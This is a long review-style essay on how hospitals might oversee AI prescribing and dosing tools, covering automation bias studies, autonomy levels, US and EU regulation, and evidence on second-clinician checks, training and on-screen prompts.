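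This looks like habitual approval, although good drafts also leave less to improve. The overseers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each draft, so trust in AI can't explain it. They all had more than five years' experience and had supervised colleagues. A first-year doctor in the same role would probably catch less.

For the blood thinner, such a system could ask the patient about earlier bleeds, collect the weight and both kidney results, and draft an order that no nurse can act on until a doctor signs it. The doctor would have better information than on the original screen, but if the draft included the full dose, she might still sign it.

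### What US prescribers would permit

American clinicians seem to want AI to do little prescribing on its own. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians, about AI that issues prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. At most 5% supported it for new prescriptions or for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs, support was 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for patients with them.

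The survey then described a system that stops and passes the case to a clinician when its calibrated confidence is too low. Of the respondents, 67.4% said they would not permit AI to prescribe without this safeguard. Few had supported AI prescribing in the first place, so they would not necessarily permit it with the safeguard either. Respondents rated a system with uncalibrated escalation as less safe than one with no escalation at all, perhaps because it would offer false reassurance. No majority agreed on who should set the confidence threshold, but only 5.3% wanted AI companies to do it.

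What clinicians wanted to see after an escalation depended on why the AI was uncertain. If the evidence did not favour any one treatment, 71.0% preferred a list of competing options and 15.3% preferred no recommendation. If the AI had data on too few similar patients, 36.9% preferred the list and 46.9% preferred no recommendation. This difference makes sense, because a model with little data on similar patients has little basis for ranking treatments. But people's preferences are an unreliable guide to what helps them. A list of options had no measurable benefit for the sepsis physicians in difficult cases, and the clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues missed more treatments when the AI abstained.

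Respondents also divided responsibility for a serious drug reaction in four scenarios. In all four, they held organizations (the developer, the regulator and the health system) more responsible on average than individuals. The average for individuals includes the patient, whom they consistently held least responsible, so the comparison understates how responsible they held the clinician. The gap was smallest when the AI had reported low confidence and escalated the case, and the clinician had agreed with it.

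LaRocco and colleagues interpret this as a willingness to accept responsibility for a decision when the uncertainty is known. This is awkward for the first-year doctor, because escalation would give her more of the responsibility in the cases where the AI is least able to help. Most respondents came from a single university-associated hospital system, and the survey did not test whether they would accept the same responsibility when they had little time to decide and did not know the patient.

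### Current US policy

Utah's prescription pilot still operates at a level that most of these prescribers would probably tolerate. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported in November that Doctronic's renewals remained in the initial phase, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every request. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board had recommended suspending the programme, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that even a renewal carries risk because a patient's laboratory values may call for a different dose or for stopping the drug. The night-shift order is dangerous because those values may call for the same changes there.

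Utah has nevertheless widened its experiments. State officials waived the rules that would have barred AI from handling prescriptions, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The state added its October pilot for initial prescriptions, which covers acne treatments, together with pilots for refills and for pelvic floor therapy care plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Nolla Health runs the acne pilot, and physicians review the AI's work in all three stages, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

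*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a similar staged review. Clinical AI would begin by monitoring and raising alerts, then make recommendations that people review, and only then take limited actions in clearly defined situations. Each step would require evidence of safe performance. The proposal comes partly from a company, healthPrecision, and has not been tested in a trial.

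The federal bill H.R. 238 would let AI qualify as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if the state authorized it and the FDA approved it. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports that the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in January 2025, and LaRocco and colleagues still describe it as a proposal in 2026. The bill would allow the highest level of autonomy without specifying when a person must be involved.

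The FDA's own documents contain little about such systems. LaRocco and colleagues report that in its draft guidance of January 2025, the agency assumed that a person would interpret the AI's output and make the decision. In guidance from January 2026, it distinguished more clearly between decision support that counts as a medical device and support that doesn't, and placed autonomous agents under FDA regulation. It had not cleared any autonomous prescribing service. LaRocco and colleagues also object that the 2025 draft relies on average accuracy before release and does not require a calibrated confidence for each decision.

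According to Tanner, 22 states had enacted a total of 33 health AI bills by the end of July 2026, so a hospital group may eventually need different settings for the same software in different states.

### The argument for more autonomy

Reducing an AI's autonomy does not always improve safety. In *Human-AI Teaming in Critical Care*, Bienefeld, Keller and Grote (2024) developed a four-level decision chart from a three-round survey of 19 data scientists and interviews with 61 intensive-care doctors and nurses. At level 1, AI brings no benefit and people do the work. At level 2, AI assists people who remain in charge. At level 3, people improve the work of an AI that could manage alone. At level 4, the AI works without human input, and people step in only to fix problems.

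The chart leads to level 4 if the AI is nearly perfect and raises no ethical or social objection. If the AI is less reliable, the chart leads to level 2 or 3, provided that clinicians can interpret the output or someone else is accountable for the result. If neither condition holds, clinicians should do the task themselves.

Bienefeld and colleagues argue that very reliable AI that people can't effectively control may be safer with more autonomy, because human supervision then adds work but little protection. Suppose a novice reviews every order from the dosing software, corrects 20% of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes one in 200 of the right ones. If 44 of 1,000 orders are wrong, she corrects about nine and introduces about five new errors, so 40 wrong orders remain. If better software made only five errors, she would correct one and introduce five, leaving nine wrong orders, almost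 twice as many as without her review.

The argument holds only if the AI is "nearly perfect" for the patients in question. A good average can hide weaker performance in some cases, as it did with the sepsis AI tested by Sivaraman and colleagues. In the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments the original clinicians had chosen. Where the reasonable treatments differed widely, the estimate slightly favoured the clinicians, and the AI's advantage was significantly smaller than in other cases. A hospital that gave the AI full autonomy because of its average performance would lose human judgement in the cases that most needed it.

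The people who developed the chart did not want AI to prescribe on its own either. In the final round, 90.1% of the data scientists placed prescribing at level 2, while 72.7% chose level 4 for monitoring patients' vital signs and other data. One resident said that a system that started treatment directly would be "too dangerous". These are opinions about safety, which the study did not test on patients.

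The condition about accountability is harder to defend. If a vendor accepts legal responsibility for an AI that is neither reliable nor interpretable, the chart still allows clinicians to use it at level 2 or 3. That would be fairer to the first-year doctor and would give the vendor a reason to improve the product, but it wouldn't protect patients in the meantime. Bienefeld and colleagues themselves note that as AI improves, clinicians may lose the expertise they need to check it. A hospital that later wanted to reduce the AI's autonomy might then have too few staff who could take over.

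### What a lower setting costs

Hiding recommendations from novices deprives the people who may benefit most from them. Junior anaesthetists in the trial by Yang and colleagues scored 24 points higher with AI than without it, even though a quarter of the scenarios contained planted errors. In the earlier break-even example, an AI that was wrong in 10% of cases prevented 18 errors per 100 decisions by a novice and caused four. Switching it off for her would therefore be justified only if each error it caused were at least 4.5 times as harmful as each error it prevented. That may be true of blood thinners, but it seems unlikely for most routine orders.

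The loss would be smaller if the hospital withheld only doubtful advice, or if the first-year doctor could easily reach a senior. It would be larger in a rural clinic at night. A junior who no longer gets the hospital's recommendation might also ask a chatbot on her phone the same question. The chatbot doesn't have the patient's chart and leaves no record of the exchange for the day team.

If doctors must approve every order, they will probably stop reading them after approving hundreds of correct ones. Zabolotnii and colleagues warn that too many false alarms overload human reviewers, and they recommend reserving extra checks for findings where an error would do most harm. With the confidence threshold in the earlier example, a doctor would have to review only 50 of every 1,000 orders. But the remaining 950 would include 19 wrong orders, and staff might check the 950 even less carefully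 if they believed the software had already picked out the doubtful ones.

If settings depend on experience, the hospital also has to decide who is a novice. Job titles are an inconsistent guide. In an exploratory comparison by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong advice reduced accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, which would support a lower setting for staff who are not doctors. In the g-AMIE experiment, however, nurse practitioners and physician assistants outperformed early-career doctors on many measures. They had practiced for longer than the doctors, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest that they may also have been more used to taking histories under the experiment's restrictions.

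Experience with AI is also an unclear guide. When the AI abstained, clinicians who had used decision support before missed treatments only 2 percentage points more often than when they had no AI, compared with 13 points for those who had not used it. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for statistical significance.

A hospital could count relevant cases instead. The first-year doctor has prescribed this blood thinner a few times, always to patients with healthy kidneys. A simple count of prescriptions might soon place her above the limit, but her count of patients with failing kidneys would still be zero. A kidney specialist who joined the hospital yesterday would also have a count of zero, unless someone entered her earlier experience by hand.

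## Requiring a colleague's judgement before action

A hospital can add a consultation step, which requires a second clinician to give a judgement before a decision takes effect. A first-year doctor can then still see the AI's order but can't act on it alone. She has to consult a colleague even if she feels sure of the order or dreads making the call.

### Who gives the second judgement

Hospitals can choose between four main forms of consultation. The response times in the table are illustrative.

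| Form | Who must answer | What they see | Time to answer | If they don't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior sign-off | The senior on call | The junior's account by phone, or the record on a laptop at home | 30 minutes | The order waits, and the junior rings the next senior on the list |
| Second clinician at the same level | Another doctor on duty | The patient, the record and the first doctor's account | Until the next scheduled check, perhaps four hours | The order waits, and the senior on call decides |
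| Pharmacist verification | The pharmacist on duty, or on call at night | The order, the patient's weight, other drugs and laboratory results | One hour | The pharmacy keeps the drug, and the junior rings the senior |
| AI contacts the senior itself | The senior on call | Whatever the software sends | 15 minutes | The order waits, and the software tries the next senior and tells the junior |

In all four, the order stays on hold if nobody answers. If a hospital let unanswered requests through after an hour, it would create another veto window, and an order could go ahead while the senior was asleep.

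Senior sign-off builds on the way hospitals already divide responsibility. *'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) describes the system in England and Wales, where each admitted patient has a named consultant (a fully qualified specialist) responsible for their care. Seniors there often question juniors closely to test their knowledge and proposals. A senior who just taps "approve" on a phone asks no questions, so this kind of sign-off loses much of its value. Morgan and colleagues also note that the difference in authority can keep juniors from sharing opinions and even facts, and a senior at home may have no other way to learn those facts.

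A colleague at the same level is easier to find at night than a senior one, and less awkward to ask. But two first-year doctors who have never given the drug to a patient with failing kidneys may well make the same mistake.

A pharmacist is more likely to know the danger. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, an editorial by Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026), proposes that a pharmacist and the prescriber both validate any AI proposal to start a treatment or adjust a dose. Its list of high-risk drugs includes blood thinners. It also calls for the software to disclose the data it relied on and to name any missing value that could change its advice, such as a recent kidney result. A pharmacist could then see that the night-shift dose was based on the admission result. The editorial says that the proposal still needs testing.

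Software that contacts the senior doctor directly spares the junior an embarrassing call. No hospital trial of this arrangement appears to exist. Like any automatic alarm, the software would depend on detecting the problem, so if it missed the evening's kidney result, it would not contact anyone. It should also notify the junior when it contacts the senior. Otherwise she learns nothing from the exchange, and each doctor may assume the other is dealing with the patient.

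### Why the second judgement should be independent

An independent check is a second judgement formed before the checker sees the first one or the AI's answer. Its value depends on how often both clinicians miss the same error:

P(both miss) = P(junior misses) × P(senior misses, given that the junior missed)

Suppose the junior misses 80% of wrong orders and a senior who judges independently misses 30% of those. Then 24% of wrong orders get through (0.80 × 0.30). If the senior instead misses 60% because they have already seen the AI's answer and heard that the junior agrees with it, 48% get through (0.80 × 0.60). Out of 1,000 wrong orders, the independent senior stops 560 that the junior missed, and the influenced senior stops 320.

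These figures are illustrative, but how the junior asks her question plausibly affects the second factor. "The AI suggests the full dose and I agree, is that all right?" invites a one-word answer. If she instead describes the patient, reads out the latest results and asks what the senior would give, the senior has to work out a dose. They can then compare it with the AI's. This takes longer, but it gives the senior a reason to ask about the kidneys.

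Even if the senior doesn't see the AI's answer, the two doctors will tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. Suppose half of the wrong orders contain a plain error, which the junior misses 60% of the time and the senior 10%. The other half contain a hidden error, which the junior always misses and the senior misses 50% of the time. On average the junior still misses 80% and the senior 30%. But together they miss 28%, rather than the 24% expected if their misses were statistically independent, because the errors that reach the senior are mostly the hidden ones.

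Shared information is a greater danger. If the senior opens the same summary screen and sees only the kidney result from admission, she may approve the full dose however carefully she thinks. An independent check on the night shift requires her to look at the laboratory results themselves or have someone read them to her.

### Every order or only some

A hospital can require a second judgement for every AI order or only when something triggers it.

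| Rule | Would it catch the night-shift order? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every order | It would reach the senior | Errors that a tired senior passes because nearly all the orders are right |
| High-risk drugs | It would reach the senior, because blood thinners are on the list | Errors with ordinary drugs |
| Low AI confidence | Only if the software has read the evening's result | Confident errors |
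| Disagreement between clinician and AI | No, because the doctor believes the dose | Errors that the clinician shares or accepts |
| A novice's first cases with a tool | Only if she is still within the limit | Errors in unusual cases that come later |

Having a senior check every order takes a lot of time. At one children's hospital, a double-check of a drug dose took 6.4 minutes on average, according to *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020). The dosing software in the earlier example makes 44 errors in 1,000 orders. The junior misses about 35 of them, and the senior stops about 25 of those. If a senior's independent check also takes 6.4 minutes, checking all 1,000 orders takes about 107 hours, or more than four hours for each error stopped.

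If the senior checks only the 50 orders for patients with falling kidney function, she stops 14 errors in just over five hours, or one every 23 minutes. However, about 11 errors that she would have caught under the broader rule now reach patients. The hospital also needs a way to identify those 50 patients, and the software's own confidence may not identify them.

Checking every order also gives the senior more chances to make a correct order wrong. If she wrongly changed 3% of the 956 correct orders, she would introduce about 29 errors, more than the 25 she removed. At the same rate, she would introduce about one error among the 50 selected orders.

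*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units that care for newborn babies, seems to favour having a second nurse check all drugs, but its comparison did not adjust for other differences between the units. Of the 34 units in which a second nurse checked only the preparation of high-risk drugs, 24 reported at least five medical errors a year, compared with 8 of the 30 in which a second nurse checked all drugs and 9 of the 24 with no second check. It would be odd if checking some drugs were worse than checking none, so the units may also have differed in how readily they reported errors or in how ill their babies were.

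Requiring review only for a novice's first cases has the advantage of being temporary. A senior colleague might review her first 20 orders with the software, then stop if she has handled them well. But 20 ordinary patients would teach her little about treating people with failing kidneys. For blood thinners, the hospital could also list high-risk situations that always require a second judgement.

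### When the clinician and the AI disagree

The philosophers Kempt and Nagel have proposed a "rule of disagreement", under which physicians must get another physician's opinion whenever an AI diagnosis contradicts their own. They argue that two physicians can exchange reasons and share responsibility for the result, which a physician and an AI cannot do on equal terms.

In the earlier two-answer example, the novice alone was right 60% of the time and the AI 86%. They would disagree in 42.8% of cases, and a senior would hear about all of these, including 60% of the AI's errors. The other 40% of those errors would go unreported because the novice had made the same mistake. This is the best case for the rule because it assumes that the novice settles on her own answer before seeing the AI's. If she opens a finished order and believes it, she has no disagreement to report.

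In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) test the rule on an invented patient much like the one on the night shift. The patient is 75 and has a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding and chronic kidney disease. An AI called PE-TER recommends a full-dose blood thinner, but Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, would give no treatment and monitor the patient closely.

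Dr Parker could defer to the AI, PE-TER, which has compared this patient with many others, but it may not account for the patient's fear of blood thinners after earlier bad experiences. She could overrule it, as many guidelines allow, but Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidelines rarely include criteria for when to do so. Rejecting the recommendation outright would also waste whatever is useful in it, even though it might lead her to a compromise such as a short course of the drug.

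They object that a second opinion takes time and may not settle anything. A lung clot can need prompt treatment, and the second doctor might propose a third plan. Neither objection is very strong in their own example. The patient is stable and Dr Parker's plan is to wait and watch, so there is time for a short phone call. If the second doctor does propose a third plan, Dr Parker has learned that the choice is harder than it seemed from the AI's single recommendation. For a first-year doctor, that would be a good reason to ask the senior to come in.

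Pozzi and colleagues argue that agreement between clinician and AI can also be a problem, which is a more important point for novices. They also argue that people should first establish what a disagreement is about. If PE-TER has used an old kidney result, someone can correct it. If the facts are not in dispute and the disagreement is about how to weigh a bleed against a clot, the patient's wishes matter more than another opinion on the data.

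Disagreement with an AI can unsettle even trained clinicians. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports on simulated UK consultations about diabetes and childbirth, with actors as patients and a mock AI. All the clinicians were experienced enough to make independent decisions in their specialty. One said that a conflicting recommendation "made me second guess myself quite a lot". Another lost confidence for the rest of that consultation and the next. By contrast, 54% of 929 doctors in an Alan Turing Institute survey expected to feel confident ignoring an AI they disagreed with.

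One participant in the simulations also said they "probably would have picked up the phone" to a diabetes colleague if they had not had the tool. This is only one remark, but it directly describes how the tool can replace such a call.

Lawton and colleagues recommend that hospitals not treat AI as a senior colleague, and that they tell staff how to handle conflicts with it. A consultation rule would give the first-year doctor a definite next step, so she would not have to choose between following the software and overruling it on her own authority.

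### Evidence from hospitals

The best clinical evidence for a second judgement is a French trial, *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018). Three times a day, emergency doctors briefly presented their patients to another emergency doctor, who gave feedback. Six departments each worked with and without this routine, in random order, for ten days at a time. The researchers examined a random sample of 1,680 patients without knowing which had received cross-checking.

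Adverse events, which included near misses, affected 54 of 840 patients with cross-checking (6.4%) and 90 of 840 without it (10.7%). That is one fewer affected patient for every 24 with cross-checking. The improvement came mainly from near misses, which fell by 47%. Preventable serious events fell by 29%, but that could be due to chance.

In this trial, which did not involve AI, the second doctor heard the first doctor's account, so the check was not fully independent. The check may have worked partly because the first doctor had to explain the case and the second had to respond. It also took place at fixed times, so nobody had to admit to being unsure.

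The results of more senior supervision are less encouraging. A nine-month randomised trial on the general medical service of a large academic hospital covered 22 attending physicians and 1,259 patients. Each attending spent part of the trial joining residents' daily work rounds for patients already in the hospital, and part available without joining. The error rate was 91.1 per 1,000 patient-days when attendings joined and 107.6 when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance.

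All the attendings rated the quality of care highly when they joined the rounds, compared with 80% when they did not, so their impression was a poor guide to whether they had prevented errors. The trial also differs importantly from a consultation step, which would bring in a senior for one particular order. The trial added a senior to general discussions of patients, most of whom probably had no urgent decision pending.

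Double-checking of medicines, in which two nurses verify a drug before giving it, is much more common but has weaker evidence. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* reviewed 13 studies, ten of them observational. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the review's three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the rule.

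*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* helps explain why the practice may achieve so little. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards of a children's hospital, and a reviewer later compared the observers' notes with the patients' records. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses made some kind of full check for 93.5% of these, but only 36 checks (1.0%) were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse had shared information that could influence the second.

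Mandatory double-checking had no significant association with errors. Where it was optional, nurses double-checked about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may be good at recognizing which doses need a second look, or they may take more care over a check they chose to make. But the nurses who chose to double-check may also have been more careful in general, and an observational study can't easily separate that from the effect of the check.

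This gives a hospital only weak grounds for leaving consultation to the junior's judgement. A nurse who finds a dose unfamiliar would normally have a reason to ask for a check, but a confidently worded AI order may remove it.

### Evidence from simulations and online experiments

Researchers who plant errors in a simulation can measure how many a second person catches. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses caught more planted errors with a double-check than with a single one, though the pairs still missed many.

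A randomised simulation published in 2026 tested double checks that were meant to be independent. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs in two-hour sessions, checking some sets of medicines once and others twice, with the second check done separately. They found 66.3% of the errors with a single check and 77.7% with two. Double-checking added about five minutes to each set.

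Adding a second checker helped less than the formula predicts for unrelated mistakes. A nurse checking alone missed 33.7% of errors, so two such nurses should both miss about 11%. The pairs missed about 22%, probably partly because some errors were hard for everyone. There were also signs of social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. It was clearest in nurses with less than five years' experience, who detected 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers.

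Only experienced nurses benefited from the second check, with their detection rate rising from 63.2% to 82.5%. The rate among early-career nurses fell from 73.0% to 67.0%, which could be due to chance. This is a serious problem for any plan to pair two juniors. A second check may help little if the junior relaxes because she knows it is coming.

Direct evidence on second opinions alongside AI comes from online workers doing a non-medical task. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) had them decide whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answer for each review, and 15 of the 20 answers were right. In the first experiment, which had 428 participants, some also saw another worker's answer for every review.

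The second opinion reduced over-reliance on the AI, but people also followed it less often when it was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer and felt more confident in their correct answers.

The quality of the second opinions probably explains part of this. In one group, they came from workers who agreed with the AI on only 30% of the reviews, or about six out of 20. The AI was wrong on five. If the workers were right on all five of those, and the AI was right on all six where they agreed, the workers were right on 11 out of 20 at best, which is little better than a coin toss. Yet their opinions reduced over-reliance the most. An opinion that often contradicts the AI will expose some of its errors even if the adviser has no expertise.

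In the second experiment, with 516 participants, Lu and colleagues told some people that the second opinion came from another AI. The effects were much the same, so the content of the opinion mattered more than its stated source. If that holds on a ward, a senior helps by knowing more than the junior using the AI, and a signature from someone equally uncertain adds little. It may not hold, though, because a junior may follow a senior on rank alone, while the film reviewers had no reason to defer to an anonymous peer.

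The third experiment let participants ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Across all 336 participants, the pattern was similar to before, but decisions were no longer slower. Among those who asked at least once, over-reliance fell without a rise in under-reliance, though only when the available opinions usually agreed with the AI. This gives some support to targeted consultation. However, these participants chose to ask, and a novice who believes a wrong order may never do so.

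### Delay, workload and routine signatures

A consultation step delays treatment, and some patients can't wait. Emergencies need an exemption, with a review afterwards so that staff don't use it for routine cases. Since the blood thinner builds up over repeated doses, the hospital might release the first dose and hold the second until the senior colleague answers. That would not suit every patient, because a single dose might harm someone with recent bleeding.

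Senior workload is harder to reduce. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues warn that checking AI recommendations could add to pharmacists' work, especially where staffing is poor or records are incomplete. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 14 studies of why nurses follow or skip double-checking rules and found that nurses were often interrupted, short of time or unable to find a second nurse. A hospital that adds a consultation step without freeing anyone to do it can expect the same problems. Narrow triggers help most, because seniors get fewer calls and more of the orders they check are actually wrong.

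Busy staff may also sign for a check without exercising the judgement it requires. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, describes the required second check as "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating a check on an unchanged dose because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In the night-shift case the dose is also unchanged, but the patient's kidney function has changed. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioid painkillers, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. Only 48% checked the dose, which was the item checked most often.

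Better reminders may not be enough. Zhao and colleagues report that training, visual reminders and barcode systems increased how often nurses double-checked, but the evaluations were few and inconsistent. A nurse can also follow the rule every time without thinking about the dose. Asking the senior to enter her own dose instead of clicking "approve" would probably help more. The hospital could also check how often seniors opened the latest kidney result before answering. If they rarely did, the step would be adding little protection for the time it takes.

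Another objection is that sharing a decision weakens each person's responsibility for it. The early-career nurses who found fewer errors as first checkers are one example. In the trial of senior supervision, interns (first-year residents) spoke for 55 minutes when an attending joined the round, compared with 64 otherwise, and more of them felt they lacked autonomy. A junior who knows the senior will decide may stop forming her own view.

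Giving the two people different jobs should reduce this. The junior could be answerable for examining the patient and reporting the newest results, and the senior for the dose. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues would also record who made the final decision and keep that decision separate from the AI's proposal. They add that pharmacists should not be responsible for AI decisions unless they have the authority to restrict or stop the system. Lawton and colleagues similarly worry that clinicians could become "liability sinks", who take the blame for errors that designers and managers helped to cause. A senior who signs dozens of AI orders a night without time to examine them would be in that position.

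Some researchers would abolish mandatory double-checking. The opinion piece *Outdated, overused and ineffective* cites an evaluation of a hospital service that dropped this requirement for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths in hospital and length of stay did not increase over 40 months among 4,417 children. This is a good argument against having two nurses repeat the same routine check, but a weaker one against calling a senior about a junior's AI-assisted order, because the senior may know something that the junior has not considered and the software does not account for.

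### What the EU AI Act requires

European law requires human oversight of some clinical AI but does not require a second clinician. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and stop the system. As Pozzi and colleagues note, they must also be able to decide not to use it, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

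The article has a two-person rule, but only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. An organization using such a system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate.

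The word "separately" brings this close to an independent check, though the article doesn't require the second person to be unaware of the first one's conclusion. Article 14 doesn't apply this rule to drug orders, so it would not require a hospital to involve a senior colleague or a pharmacist, set a time for an answer, or hold the order until someone agreed.

Article 26 also requires hospitals and other organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not specify how much clinical knowledge these people need, so a hospital might argue that a first-year doctor who has completed a course on the software qualifies.

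These rules do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same dates.

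Medical devices belong to the second group. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the political agreement of May 2026 settled a long-running question by keeping AI-enabled devices within the high-risk rules. Dosing software that counts as a high-risk medical device must therefore meet Article 14 from August 2028. Until then, and largely afterwards, each hospital will decide whether staff must call a senior colleague.

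## Training, interface prompts and the AI's own wording

Night staff may not have time to bring in a second clinician. Training courses and on-screen prompts take less time, and they leave the decision with the first-year doctor. They protect the patient only if they lead her to check the evening's kidney result, or make her unsure enough to call someone who will ask about it.

### Training physicians to question AI

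*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could look at ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. The recommendations were error-free for half of the physicians, but for the other half the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

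The physicians given flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If performance was unaffected in the three cases without planted errors, the loss in the three cases with them was about 28 points. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the errors, since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

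These results don't show that the course was useless. Every participant had taken it, and untrained physicians might have lost more.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source, and that a colleague's mistaken note might have done as much damage. Sánchez describes an experiment that supports them, in which the same wrong advice did similar harm whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. To settle the matter, researchers would have to give physicians identical wrong advice, attribute it at random to an AI, a colleague or a reference work, and include a group that gets no advice. If automation bias is at work, the advice should do more harm when it is attributed to the AI. Adding untrained physicians to each group would show whether the 20 hours of training had helped.

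What a hospital should teach depends on whether doctors are misled by language models in particular or by any plausible wrong answer. If it is any plausible wrong answer, a course about language models is too narrow, and juniors need practice in checking doses from any source.

*Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial listing from DecenTrialz, lists doctors with provisional registration as eligible. These are usually recent graduates, so the trial could include novices.

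### Accuracy reminders and traffic lights

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested whether on-screen prompts could reduce over-trust. Seventy-two physicians with AI training judged six cases with optional recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, which again contained errors in three cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

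The group with these signals scored 7.6 points higher, though the true difference could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. Recent graduates could take part in this trial too if they had at least ten hours of training, according to DecenTrialz's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Because the group got the reminder and the colours together, nobody can tell which of them worked. The colours also showed physicians which cases needed caution, so they amounted to a second opinion from three other AIs. Planted errors suit this method because the other models are unlikely to make the same ones. On the night shift, however, all three models might use the same admission result and show a green light for the full dose. The first-year doctor might then check less carefully than she would with no light.

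General warnings seem to do little. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After students chose one, they saw an explanation attributed to ChatGPT that supported the other. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students who saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the rest.

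These students gave the AI's advice only about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier studies, so the warning had little deference to reduce. The cases were also ambiguous, so changing the diagnosis was not necessarily a mistake. The result is weaker evidence about a junior who trusts the hospital's software and has seen it produce hundreds of correct orders.

Asking doctors how far they trust the AI does not seem to be enough either. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* tested this with physicians who were reading an AI's list of possible diagnoses, with nothing on the screen to show them that they were too trusting. They were no more accurate than physicians who were not asked, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by roughly 30%.

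### Explanations and displayed probabilities

An AI's explanation gives the doctor something to check, but it can also persuade her. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, tested this by asking 257 medical students which drug to prescribe. For each of 15 patients, a student divided 100 points among five drugs, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. Only some students saw an explanation with the advice. Some saw one recommended drug, and others saw two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%.

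The AI was right 73% of the time. Its explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when it was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong, for an average gain of about three points. The explanations also made students more confident in both cases. As Khanna and colleagues point out, the model writes equally fluent explanations for right and wrong answers, so readers can't use fluency to judge whether an answer is right.

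Explanations of wrong advice did more harm when probabilities were shown, lowering performance by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points without them. A 30% chance that another drug was better should have encouraged caution, but Khanna and colleagues think that a convincing explanation removed the doubt this raised. These explanations did the most harm to the more competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves, lowering their performance by 12.4 points. This is unfortunate for consultation, because juniors who know their limits are also the most likely to ring a senior.

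In this experiment GPT-4o supplied the recommendation, the probabilities and the explanation, so the same mistake could affect all three. The result therefore doesn't contradict the traffic-light trial, where other models supplied the ratings.

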